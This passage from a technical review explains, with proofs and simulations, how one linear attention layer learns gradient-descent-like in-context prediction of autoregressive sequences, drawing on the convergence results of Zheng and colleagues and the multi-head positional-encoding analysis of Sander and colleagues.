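Zheng and colleagues train every entry of the six blocks, so there are 150 trainable parameters when $d = 5$. They keep the noise-free sequences and the diagonal unitary $W$ but draw the first element at random. They also divide the attention sum at position $t$ by $t - 1$, so the step size shrinks as the context grows and no longer has to be a compromise between lengths. They study gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) on the population loss.

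The theorem assumes that the two weight blocks used in the construction start at $a_0 I$ and $b_0 I$, and that every other entry that affects the prediction starts at zero. The layer therefore has the form of a gradient step before training, though generally with the wrong step size.

It also needs a condition on the first element $s_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates of $s_1$. If one of those coordinates appears only to the first power, the product must average to zero. Three further averages must be finite and the same for every coordinate $j$:

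$$\kappa_1 = \mathbb{E}[s_{1,j}^4], \qquad \kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[s_{1,j}^6], \qquad \kappa_3 = \sum_{r \ne j} \mathbb{E}[s_{1,j}^2\, s_{1,r}^4] .$$

Independent and identically distributed coordinates with zero mean, such as those of a standard Gaussian vector, satisfy the condition if these moments are finite. The all-ones vector does not satisfy it, because every such product equals 1.

Under both assumptions, their Theorem 4.1 states that gradient flow converges to weights of the same form, $\tilde a I$ and $\tilde b I$ with zeros elsewhere. For training sequences of $N$ elements, the product of the two learned numbers is

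$$p^* = \tilde a \tilde b = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2 + h\,\kappa_3}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{N-2} \sum_{t=2}^{N-1} \frac{1}{t-1} .$$

The value of $h$ is about 0.05 for $N = 100$ and tends to zero as the sequences lengthen. Their Corollary 4.1 shows that the trained layer takes one gradient step on the inner objective at position $t$, starting from $W = 0$, with step size $p^*/(t-1)$. The theorem does not guarantee that this step predicts the next element well.

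### How the proof works

The proof first shows that no other weight changes during training. An off-diagonal weight in the value block would let coordinate $l$ influence the prediction for coordinate $j$. Its gradient is an average of terms that contain products such as $s_{1,j}\, s_{1,l}\, s_{1,r}^2$. If $r$ differs from both $j$ and $l$, then $s_{1,j}$ and $s_{1,l}$ both appear to the first power. If $r = j$, the product is $s_{1,j}^3\, s_{1,l}$, where $s_{1,l}$ still appears to the first power. The moment condition makes the average zero in each case. In the blocks that the construction leaves empty, the gradient is zero because the powers of $\lambda$ average to zero.

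A weight that starts at zero and has zero gradient stays at zero. The diagonal entries within one block all receive the same gradient, so each block remains a multiple of the identity. This reduces the 150 numbers to two, $a$ and $b$. With a dot for the rate of change during training, they follow

$$\dot a = c\, b\,(p^* - ab), \qquad \dot b = c\, a\,(p^* - ab),$$

where $c = (N-2)(\kappa_2 + h\kappa_3)$ is a positive constant. These are the equations of gradient flow on a much simpler surrogate loss,

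$$\tilde\ell(a, b) = \frac{c}{2}\,(p^* - ab)^2 .$$

For weights of this form, the surrogate equals the training loss divided by $d$, minus a constant. The surrogate's minimum is zero, but the training loss at that point can be well above zero because of the constant.

The surrogate is not convex. If $p^* = 0.8$, the pairs $(1, 0.8)$ and $(-1, -0.8)$ both minimise it, but their midpoint $(0, 0)$ does not. For a convex function the midpoint of two minimisers is always another minimiser, which is one reason convergence is easier to prove for convex losses.

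Zheng and colleagues instead use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires that

$$\|\nabla \ell\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(\ell - \ell_{\min})$$

for some $\mu > 0$. It means that the slope can be small only where the loss is already near its minimum, so there are no flat places higher up where training could stop. Gradient flow reduces the loss at a rate equal to the squared slope, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu u}$ after training time $u$. The function may still be curved in awkward ways, and may have many minimisers, as this one does.

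For the surrogate, the inequality holds with $\mu = c(a^2 + b^2)$, which falls to zero at $a = b = 0$. The slope vanishes there although the loss is not minimal, so the proof is complete only if training stays away from that point. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during training because its rate of change is $2a\dot a - 2b\dot b = 0$. If $|a_0| \neq |b_0|$, then $a^2 + b^2$ can never fall below $|a_0^2 - b_0^2|$. If $a_0 = b_0 \neq 0$, both numbers move directly to $\sqrt{p^*}$ or to $-\sqrt{p^*}$.

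The remaining case is $b_0 = -a_0$. The equations then keep $b = -a$, and both shrink towards zero instead of reaching the minimum. The theorem does not exclude this start, so it needs a small correction. A random start would almost never satisfy $b_0 = -a_0$ exactly, so the exception has little practical importance.

The conserved quantity also determines which of the many minimisers training reaches. When $d = 5$, $N = 100$ and the first element is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, $p^*$ is about 0.77. Both numbers end at about 0.88 if they start at $(0.1, 0.1)$ or $(2, 2)$, but they end at about 0.51 and 1.50 if they start at $(0.5, 1.5)$. Their product is the same in all three cases, so the learned algorithm is too.

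The theorem thus assumes less than Sander and colleagues do, who constrain the blocks to stay diagonal. But it still assumes that the layer has the right form when training starts. It shows that training preserves this form and corrects the step size. It does not show that training finds the form from arbitrary weights.

### Simulations of the learned weights

Zheng and colleagues tested the theorem on 10,000 training sequences of length 100 and dimension 5, with another 10,000 for testing. They trained for 200 epochs with ordinary gradient descent, starting $(a, b)$ at $(0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$. The first element of each sequence was either Gaussian or sparse, meaning that one randomly chosen coordinate was $\pm c_0$ and the others were zero. For both distributions and every scale, the product $ab$ converged to the predicted value from all three starting points.

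The formula gives these values:

| First element | Product for very long sequences | Product at $N = 100$, $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Sparse, $c_0 = 0.5$ | 4 | 4 |
| Sparse, $c_0 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse, $c_0 = 2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At length 100, the two columns are too close together to test the correction $h\kappa_3$ well. Training on sequences of five elements tests it better. For a Gaussian start with standard deviation 1, the formula then gives 0.134 instead of 0.2, and the trained product again agreed with the formula.

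Zheng and colleagues also ran experiments without the assumption about the initial weights. They drew the initial entries of every block from Gaussian distributions at three scales, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The trained blocks still had the diagonal pattern of the construction, but the entries along each diagonal were no longer equal. The test results were the same as before.

The entries are unequal because each coordinate has its own pair $(a_j, b_j)$, and the loss on long sequences depends almost entirely on the products $a_j b_j$. The pairs start from different random values, and training does little to make them equal. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as gradient descent with a different learning rate in each dimension.

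These runs are the best evidence in the paper that training can find the gradient step as well as preserve it. The evidence is limited because all the experiments used one random seed and five dimensions, and the paper reports no error bars. The single layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained provide some independent support. Their sequences also began with Gaussian vectors, but their context matrices don't commute, a case the theorem does not cover.

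### The all-ones start

The all-ones start of Sander and colleagues violates the moment condition, and Zheng and colleagues examine it separately. They first force the two important blocks to stay diagonal by masking, which means setting the gradients of all off-diagonal entries to zero during training. Gradient flow then converges to the gradient step again (their Theorem 4.3), with the product

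$$\tilde a \tilde b = \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)h} .$$

For $d = 5$ and $N = 100$ this is 0.83. For very long sequences it approaches 1, which gives a step size of $1/(t-1)$.

Without the mask, the layer does not converge to the gradient step (Proposition 4.2). The proof computes the gradient at weights that have the form of the gradient step, and finds that the off-diagonal entries are under pressure to change. Each off-diagonal entry of the value block, for instance, has the gradient

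$$a^2 b \sum_{t=2}^{N-1} \frac{1}{t-1},$$

which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Gradient flow can only settle where the gradient vanishes, so it cannot settle at a working gradient step. This argument does not depend on the initial weights. It also shows that the solution of Sander and colleagues is optimal only within their six-number family, because small off-diagonal entries would lower the loss further.

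Off-diagonal weights are useful here because all the coordinates start at the same value in every sequence, and the layer can exploit that fixed relation. If each coordinate of the first element is instead $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independently of the others, the moment condition holds with $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 = 1$ and $\kappa_3 = d - 1$. The convergence theorem then applies without a mask, and its formula gives the same product that the mask produced for the all-ones start.

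This exception may matter for real language models, even though an all-ones vector is an odd choice of data. Sander and colleagues chose the vector to act as a start-of-sentence marker, and many language models begin every text with the same special token. In that respect, a fixed first element is more realistic than one drawn from a Gaussian for each sequence.

### Preconditioned gradient descent

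The proof for the all-ones start rules out plain gradient descent, but it doesn't identify what the layer learns instead, or even show that training converges. In the simulations, the two important blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which we can call $P$ and $M$, and the other blocks went to zero. The layer's prediction is then

$$\frac{1}{t-1} \sum_{i=2}^{t} M s_i s_{i-1}^* P\, s_t = -\frac{1}{t-1}\, M\, \nabla L(0)\, P\, s_t ,$$

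where the star marks the conjugate transpose. The layer still computes the gradient of the inner objective but multiplies it by fixed matrices before using it. Zheng and colleagues call this "somewhat preconditioned gradient descent".

Preconditioning corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. A plain step from zero gives the estimate $\eta W C$, where $C$ is the sum of $s_t s_t^*$ over the inputs. If $C$ is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, $\eta = 1/4$ recovers $W$ in the first direction and $\eta = 1$ recovers it in the second, so no single step size works for both. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ instead of the number $\eta$, so each direction gets its own step size. The estimate is then $WCP$, which equals $W$ when $P$ is the inverse of $C$.

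Preconditioning is well understood for regression on independent pairs, where one stored matrix can serve every task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) extends a theorem by Ahn and colleagues to show that the best matrix for one linear attention layer approaches the inverse of the input covariance as the prompt grows.

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) derives how training produces it. Each direction has its own pair of weights, which follow the same kind of coupled equations as $a$ and $b$. With $n$ examples in the prompt and input variance $v_j$ in direction $j$, the product of the pair tends to

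$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n} v_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_r v_r} .$$

With 20 examples and variances of 4 and 1, the two products are 0.22 and 0.77, and they approach ¼ and 1 as the prompt grows. Directions with more variance therefore get smaller steps, as they should.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens for AR(1) sequences outside their moment condition, and their all-ones simulations support this. The analogy is imperfect because $C$ depends on $W$, so a fixed $P$ cannot be the inverse of $C$ in every sequence. The trained layer's matrix $M$ also mixes the coordinates of the answers, which an ordinary input preconditioner does not.

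For long sequences, the departure from a plain gradient step is probably small. At $N = 100$, the sum in the off-diagonal gradient is about 5.2, while the terms that fix the diagonal entries are proportional to $N - 2 = 98$. This size comparison is consistent with the strong diagonals in the simulations, but it is not a proof.

### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Later proofs still often use special starting weights, even for regression. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts its gradient flow from a small multiple of the identity, which again lets each coordinate evolve separately and gives a conservation law. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a model which writes out intermediate estimates comes close to performing several gradient steps. Its proof sets the irrelevant blocks to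 zero at the start and fixes one weight at −1 throughout training.

Another simplification is to train the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ as a single matrix, when a real transformer trains its factors separately. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses separate key, query and value matrices. When training starts from small weights and two further sets of weights are fixed at unit size, the matrices keep equal norms and training reduces to one differential equation. This equation describes gradient flow on the merged model's loss, with that model's single parameter replaced by the fifth power of a new one. Keeping the matrices separate therefore changes the speed of training, but the result gives some reassurance that merging them does not by itself create the solution. However, the data are again regression prompts.

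Another way to avoid the non-convexity is to enlarge the set of parameters. Letey and colleagues combine the weights of linear attention into one matrix on which the prediction depends linearly, so ridge regression gives the best matrix directly. They identify the lowest loss for correlated regression prompts this way, but do not analyse how training reaches it.

The same method can produce an optimum that no actual layer can match. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts made of several binary sequences, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend on the previous one. The paper's enlarged problem is strictly convex and has a unique best solution, but for inputs of ten symbols it has 660 parameters, while the layer has only 121. Finding layer weights that realise the best solution is NP-hard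 in general, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The gradient step for AR(1) sequences avoids this difficulty because its weights are known explicitly, but other sequential tasks may not have an explicit solution.

Omitting the softmax is a harder simplification to avoid. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) studies next-token prediction with softmax attention, but the matrices that generate its sequences stay the same throughout training. The model can store them in its weights, so the analysis does not show how a softmax layer would learn to estimate a new $W$ from each sequence. For noisy sequences, Cole and colleagues answer how accurately a transformer with well-chosen weights could predict, and they list which algorithm a trained transformer learns as a separate question.

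## How heads and positional encoding recover the rule from unprepared tokens

The training results so far concern layers that receive augmented tokens, each containing two neighbouring elements. Sander and colleagues also analyse a linear attention layer in which each token is only $s_t$. No single token contains a transition, so the layer has to recover the rule by comparing elements at different positions. A learned positional encoding determines which positions it uses.

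When the context matrices commute, the layer on raw tokens can predict perfectly, but a single gradient step cannot. With $d = 5$ and sequences of up to 50 elements, the best gradient step in the previous section's six-number family still has 31 per cent of the squared error of always predicting zero. The layer does better because its several heads can treat the coordinates separately, but it also needs an unusual choice of query.

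### The multi-head formula

As before, the sequences start at the all-ones vector and $W$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of modulus 1, so coordinate $i$ of $s_t$ is $\lambda_i^{t-1}$. Sander and colleagues also keep the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ diagonal in every head throughout training. In head $h$, the first product has diagonal entries $a_{h,1}, \dots, a_{h,d}$ and the second has $b_{h,1}, \dots, b_{h,d}$.

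The query is $s_{T-1}$, the second-to-last element. The score multiplies each coordinate of $s_t$ by the complex conjugate of the same coordinate of the query. For a number of modulus 1 the conjugate is the inverse, so the score in head $h$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_{h,j}\, \lambda_j^{t-1}\, \overline{\lambda_j^{T-2}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_{h,j}\, \lambda_j^{\,t-T+1} .$$

The positional encoding multiplies this score by a learned number $P_{T-1,t}$, and the value supplies $b_{h,i} \lambda_i^{t-1}$ to coordinate $i$ of the output. Summing over heads and positions gives the prediction

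$$\hat s_{T+1,i} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{T-1,t} \sum_{j=1}^{d} G_{ij}\, \lambda_j^{\,t-T+1}\, \lambda_i^{\,t-1}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} b_{h,i}\, a_{h,j} .$$

If $A$ and $B$ are the $H \times d$ matrices with one head per row, then $G = B^\top A$. The $H$ heads affect the prediction only through this one $d \times d$ matrix.

### Two departures from practice

The layer has no residual connection. It uses the second-to-last token, at position $T-1$, as its query but also attends to the last token, at position $T$. In an ordinary causal transformer, the query comes from the last token, and position $T-1$ cannot attend to position $T$. The element to be predicted, $s_{T+1}$, is still hidden from the layer.

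The missing residual connection matters little here. It would add $s_{T-1}$ to the output, but the layer could cancel this term by giving position $T-1$ a weight of $-1$, because that position's score with itself is the same for every $W$ ($\lambda_j^0 = 1$).

The choice of query matters much more. The sequences 1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1 have factors 1 and −1, so their next elements are 1 and −1 respectively. If the last element is the query, it is 1 in both cases, and the layer multiplies it by $s_t^2$, which is also 1 in both. The output is therefore the same, and a residual connection would not separate the sequences either.

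The same happens for any $W$ and $-W$. The key and value come from the same token, so a sign change in that token cancels, and the output changes sign exactly when the query does. With the last element as the query, an output that is right for $W$ has the wrong sign for $-W$. If $W$ and $-W$ are equally likely, as under the uniform distribution on the circle, a single linear layer on raw tokens can do no better than predict zero. Sander and colleagues call the shifted query necessary for zero loss and leave the ordinary query to future work.

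The shift gives the layer access to two neighbouring elements at once, which is part of what augmented tokens would provide, even though the tokens themselves are unprepared. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer could supply the same query by copying the previous element forward.

### One head for each coordinate

Suppose the positional encoding gives weight 1 to the last token and 0 to all others, and $G$ is the identity. Only one term of the formula remains, and the prediction is

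$$\lambda_i \cdot \lambda_i^{T-1} = \lambda_i^T ,$$

which is coordinate $i$ of $s_{T+1}$. The in-context map is the elementwise product $\bar s_{T-1} \odot s_T$, which equals $\lambda$. The prediction map multiplies this estimate by $s_T$.

When the rule is multiplication by a single complex number, $\lambda = i$, the sequence 1, $i$, −1 continues with $-i$. Multiplying the conjugate of the second element by the third recovers the rule, since $-i \times -1 = i$. Multiplying this by the last element gives the next one, $i \times -1 = -i$.

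The conjugate works only because it equals the inverse. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the same calculation gives an estimate of $4 \times 8 = 32$ instead of $8 / 4 = 2$, because this layer's attention can multiply elements but not divide them. The starting element also has to be known in advance. The weights can be set to account for any fixed start with no zero coordinates, but if a new sequence started at twice that value, the prediction would be eight times as large instead of twice as large. The estimate also doesn't average out noise, because it uses only the last transition.

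Proposition 3 of Sander and colleagues says that, up to scale, this is the only way to reach zero loss for unitary matrices with independent entries. At zero loss, the prediction and $\lambda_i^T$ must agree as polynomials in the $\lambda$'s:

- Only the last token, with $j = i$, produces the power $\lambda_i^T$, so $P_{T-1,T}\, G_{ii} = 1$.
- For $j \ne i$, the last token also produces $\lambda_j \lambda_i^{T-1}$, which has no counterpart in the target, so $G_{ij} = 0$.
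- Every other position produces a lower power of $\lambda_i$ with nothing to cancel it, so its positional weight is zero.

$G$ is then a nonzero multiple of the identity and has rank $d$. A product $B^\top A$ of matrices with $H$ rows has rank at most $H$, so zero loss requires at least $d$ heads.

### What orthogonality between heads means

Sander and colleagues describe the condition $G_{ij} = 0$ as orthogonality between heads. Column $j$ of $A$ lists how strongly each head uses coordinate $j$ in its scores, and column $i$ of $B$ lists how strongly each head writes to coordinate $i$. For $i \ne j$, these two columns must be orthogonal, so that the contributions of coordinate $j$ to the estimate for coordinate $i$ cancel when summed over the heads.

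The simplest solution has $A = B = I$, and then head $h$ estimates $\lambda_h$ and does nothing else. But individual heads don't have to specialise. With $d = 2$, another solution is

$$A = B = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

For coordinate 1, the first head contributes $\tfrac12(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\lambda_1^{T-1}$ and the second contributes $\tfrac12(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\lambda_1^{T-1}$. Each contribution is wrong by itself, but their sum is $\lambda_1^T$, so someone inspecting one head at a time could easily miss the rule.

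The model needs no more than $d$ heads, which Sander and colleagues connect with earlier findings that trained transformers often lose little performance when researchers remove some of their heads. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular head can be removed, though. If two heads each supply half of the same estimate, deleting one halves the prediction.

### Rotations and a trigonometric identity

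Real rotations allow a different solution. Their eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, $e^{i\theta}$ and $e^{-i\theta}$, so a rotation in an even dimension $d$ splits into $d/2$ planes with one angle each. Within a plane, let $R_\theta$ be the rotation by $\theta$. It satisfies

$$2\cos\theta\, R_\theta - I = R_{2\theta} .$$

Applying this to $s_{T-1}$ gives $s_{T+1} = 2\cos\theta\, s_T - s_{T-1}$. The right-hand side requires only the last two elements and the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors, that cosine is their dot product, which an attention score computes.

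At 60 degrees, $2\cos\theta = 1$, and the identity reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which is the rotation by 120 degrees. A sequence that starts at $(1, 0)$ continues to $(0.5, 0.87)$. The dot product of these two is ½, so the layer predicts $2 \times \tfrac12 \times (0.5, 0.87) - (1, 0) = (-0.5, 0.87)$, the correct next element.

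The positional encoding now gives weight 2 to the last token and −1 to the one before it. One head per plane is enough because the prediction uses the same number, $\cos\theta$, for both coordinates of the plane. The cosine is the same for clockwise and anticlockwise turns, so the direction comes from the two tokens themselves. As with unitary matrices, the number of heads equals the number of independent angles, so a $d$-dimensional rotation needs only $d/2$ heads.

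Proposition 6 describes all the zero-loss solutions for rotations. After rescaling, $G$ consists of one identical 2 × 2 block per plane, and the blocks and positional weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ g & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{T-1,T} = 1, \qquad P_{T-1,T-1} = -\frac{g}{1+g} .$$

Here $g$ can be any number except −1. Setting $g = 0$ gives the solution for unitary matrices, which selects the last token, and $g = 1$ gives the trigonometric one. With fewer than $d$ heads, $G$ cannot have full rank. This is possible only when $g = 1$, so the layer has to use the trigonometric solution. With $d$ or more heads, the loss alone does not determine which solution the layer uses.

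In terms of the earlier definition, Sander and colleagues take the in-context map to be $\lambda^2$ and the prediction map to be multiplication by $s_{T-1}$.

### Whether training reaches these solutions

For unitary matrices, the training loss at length $T$ splits into three terms, none of which can be negative. Write $p_t$ for $P_{T-1,t}$ and $\mathbf 1$ for the all-ones vector. The loss is then

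$$\| p_T G - I \|_F^2 \;+\; \|G\|_F^2 \sum_{t < T-1} p_t^2 \;+\; \|G \mathbf 1\|^2\, p_{T-1}^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. (The published formula, in Proposition 4, counts part of the $p_{T-1}^2$ term twice, but it has the same minimisers.)

If the positional encoding already selects the last token and only the heads are trained, the remaining loss is a multiple of $\|B^\top A - I\|_F^2$. Minimising it is a two-factor matrix factorisation, the problem of finding two matrices with a given product. Sander and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2021), which shows that training reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

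Training the positional weight as well adds a third factor, and the theorem no longer applies. When the factors are single numbers, the two-factor loss $(ab - 1)^2$ has zero slope at $a = b = 0$, but moving both numbers to $\varepsilon$ lowers it by about $2\varepsilon^2$. The loss curves downwards in that direction, so the point is a strict saddle, which gradient descent avoids from almost every start. With three factors, the loss is $(pab - 1)^2$, and moving all three numbers from zero to $\varepsilon$ lowers it by only about $2\varepsilon^3$. This loss has no curvature at zero, so the argument about strict saddles fails. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, note that such non-strict saddles exist in every linear network with three or more layers.

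Sander and colleagues partly settle the case with one head and one dimension. They prove in Proposition 5 that gradient flow on $(pab-1)^2$ converges to $pab = 1$ if $|pab - 1| < 1$ at the start. Under this condition the loss starts below 1, and gradient flow never raises it, so training cannot stop at the other stationary points, which all have $pab = 0$ and a loss of 1.

The differences $p^2 - a^2$ and $a^2 - b^2$ stay constant during training, as $a^2 - b^2$ did for the gradient step. This extends the result to almost every starting point. If $pab$ is negative, $p$, $a$ and $b$ all shrink in magnitude, and the smallest crosses zero while the other two are still nonzero. The product then becomes positive and the proposition applies. This fails only if the two smallest are equal in magnitude. If $pab$ is 2 or more, it falls until it reaches 1.

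Sander and colleagues list convergence as an open problem when $A$ and $B$ are matrices, even for $T_{\max} = 2$. The rotation case is also open. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) had already made the more general conjecture that gradient flow in linear networks of any depth reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

Later work has made progress but has not settled the question. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for products of four square matrices from small random starts. The target must have equal singular values, as the identity does. But the proof relies on an added penalty that keeps neighbouring factors balanced in size, and for real matrices it guarantees success with a probability of only about one half. In an idealised version with exactly balanced factors,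 training with real matrices fails at least half the time. This resembles the tie in the scalar case, where factors of equal size with a negative product shrink to zero.

Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, proves that the loss converges from every starting point, but only for two factors and losses with bounded gradients, which excludes squared error. Neither result covers two matrices and a shared positional weight, so the original question still appears to be open.

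The experiments suggest that the unproved result is true. Sander and colleagues trained the heads and the positional encoding together from random initializations, with $d = 10$ and $T = 15$. They used ten heads for unitary matrices. For rotations they used eight, which is fewer than $d$ but more than the five required. The loss became arbitrarily small in both cases, and the trained weights matched Propositions 3 and 6, including a low-rank $G$ for the rotations.

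### When training produces smooth encodings

A layer can predict well without learning the exact selector if the rules in its training data vary little. To study this, Sander and colleagues fix $G = I$ and train only the positional encoding. Each coordinate then becomes a separate problem with one factor $\lambda$. They draw $\lambda = e^{i\theta/\mu}$ with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. At each step, the sequence may turn by any angle when $\mu = 1$, but by at most 1.2 degrees when $\mu = 300$.

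The optimal encoding still gives all its weight to the last token. But when every sequence turns slowly, neighbouring elements are nearly equal, so moving weight between them hardly changes the prediction. At $\mu = 300$ and $T = 2$, an encoding that splits its weight equally between the two tokens has a mean squared error of only 0.00015.

Proposition 7 expresses this through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Up to a constant factor, its entries are

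$$H_{t,t'} = \frac{\sin(4\pi (t'-t)/\mu)}{4\pi (t'-t)/\mu} ,$$

with ones on the diagonal. For $\mu = 1$ this is the identity matrix, so gradient descent learns all the positional weights equally fast. At $\mu = 300$ the entry for adjacent positions is 0.9997. As $\mu$ grows, the largest eigenvalue tends to $T$ and all the others tend to zero. The problem is then ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss is steep in one direction and almost flat in the rest.

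Gradient descent moves quickly along the steep direction of the loss and very little along the flat ones. If training starts from zero and stops early, the weights stay near zero along the flat directions, much as if the loss included a penalty on large weights. The difference between neighbouring weights lies along one of these flat directions, so it stays small and the positional encoding stays smooth.

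In the experiment, Sander and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of up to 30 elements, values of $\mu$ from 50 to 300, and a positional encoding initialized at zero. They stopped training once the loss fell below 0.001. They report a weight close to 1 on the last token and leave it out of the plots. The other weights varied smoothly with position and depended mainly on the distance between tokens. At large $\mu$, recent tokens had more influence.

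The paper compares these patterns with the cosine encodings that engineers built into transformers for machine translation. The resemblance is based on a visual comparison. The smoothness also depends on when training stops, because enough further training would bring the weights closer to the exact selector. The optimiser, as well as the minimum of the loss, can therefore affect what a layer computes in context.

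### Matrices that do not commute, and the softmax

Without shared eigenvectors, the heads can no longer process each coordinate separately. One transition doesn't determine a general $W$, and on raw tokens this layer cannot sum past transitions as the gradient step does.

Sander and colleagues tested the layer on general orthogonal matrices with $d = 10$, using about 16,000 training sequences of 50 elements. They removed the diagonal constraint and passed the positional weights through a softmax, which stabilised training. Adding heads brought no significant gain at first, but it helped once they duplicated every token, replacing $s_t$ with $(s_t, s_t)$. The errors in their plot then fell from between 0.35 and 1 at the start of training to between about 0.06 and 0.08, still well above the near-zero loss in the commuting case.

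They do not explain why duplicating the tokens helps. Duplication adds no information. If each head has full-size weight matrices, it does not let the model express new functions either, because the score for duplicated tokens depends only on the sum of four $d \times d$ blocks, which is itself a $d \times d$ matrix. The gain more likely comes from easier training, but nobody has shown this.

A separate run with $d = 5$ and duplicated tokens tested for orthogonality. All heads started with the same weights, apart from small random differences. After training, the sum of $B_h^\top B_h$ over the heads, where $B_h$ is the full matrix $W_O W_V$ of head $h$, showed an orthogonal pattern, and individual heads had specialised in particular coordinates. This measure leaves out the query and key weights, so it doesn't test the condition in Proposition 3 directly.

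Sander and colleagues compared linear and softmax attention at $d = 1$ and $T = 10$, with and without a perceptron of hidden width 32, and found that a softmax prevents learning in the commuting case. For one head without a perceptron, the earlier argument about the doubling and halving sequences extends to sequences of vectors with constant length and to scores that depend on content. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1, … forces the fixed multiple in the head's output to be 1. For a sequence that turns by 10 degrees per step, the average of several points on the circle lies inside the circle, so it cannot equal the next element, which is a new point on the circle.

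The failure is specific to such shallow models. In *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Sander and Peyré (2024) construct deep transformers, including softmax ones, whose predictions become exact for any orthogonal $W$ as depth and then sequence length grow, with no commutativity requirement. Their model starts from raw elements, but its first layer uses positional encoding and a perceptron to pair each element with its predecessor, which recreates a form of augmented token. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training from a random start would find them.

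## Where a single layer fails on dependent data

A layer can learn the gradient step exactly and still predict badly. Zheng and colleagues' convergence theorem fixes the weights of the trained layer, so its output on a new sequence is known too. With augmented tokens and no noise, Zheng and colleagues find that the prediction after $T$ elements is

$$\hat s_{T+1} = W \Big( \frac{p^*}{T-1}\, C \Big) s_T, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} s_t s_t^* .$$

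The correct next element is $W s_T$, so the prediction is right only if the matrix in brackets leaves $s_T$ unchanged. That matrix is the state covariance times $p^*$, a number that training fixes for all sequences. The covariance varies between sequences, and a fixed number cannot compensate for that.

### Gaussian starting vectors

In these sequences $W$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of modulus 1. Dividing coordinate $j$ of the prediction by the correct value gives

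$$\frac{\hat s_{T+1,j}}{s_{T+1,j}} = p^* \Big( s_{1,j}^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} s_{1,k}^2 \cdot \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{m=1}^{T-1} (\lambda_k / \lambda_j)^m \Big) .$$

The sum over $k$ is interference from the other coordinates. Each inner average is taken over points on the unit circle, which largely cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{T-1}$, or about 0.1 at $T = 100$, and it tends to zero as the context grows. The remaining term is $p^* s_{1,j}^2$, so the layer multiplies each coordinate of the correct answer by a number that depends on that coordinate's initial value.

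Suppose the first element is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. For long training sequences, $p^*$ approaches the fourth moment divided by the sixth:

$$p^* \to \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2} .$$

The multiplier is then $s_{1,j}^2 / (5\sigma^2)$. The average of $s_{1,j}^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the average multiplier is 1/5 (Zheng and colleagues, Proposition 4.1). This average holds for test sequences of any length, because the interference averages to zero over $W$ even when it is large in a single sequence. A longer context therefore doesn't bring the ratio closer to 1.

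The multipliers average 1/5 but differ between coordinates, so rescaling the whole prediction would not give the correct vector. With $\sigma = 1$ and a start at $(0.5, 2)$, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.8, so the prediction has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. About 68 per cent of coordinates get a multiplier below 0.2, and about 2.5 per cent get one above 1.

Rescaling would in fact make the predictions worse. In the long-context limit, the mean squared error per coordinate is

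$$\mathbb{E}\big[ s_{1,j}^2 (1 - p\, s_{1,j}^2)^2 \big] = \sigma^2 - 6p\,\sigma^4 + 15p^2\sigma^6 ,$$

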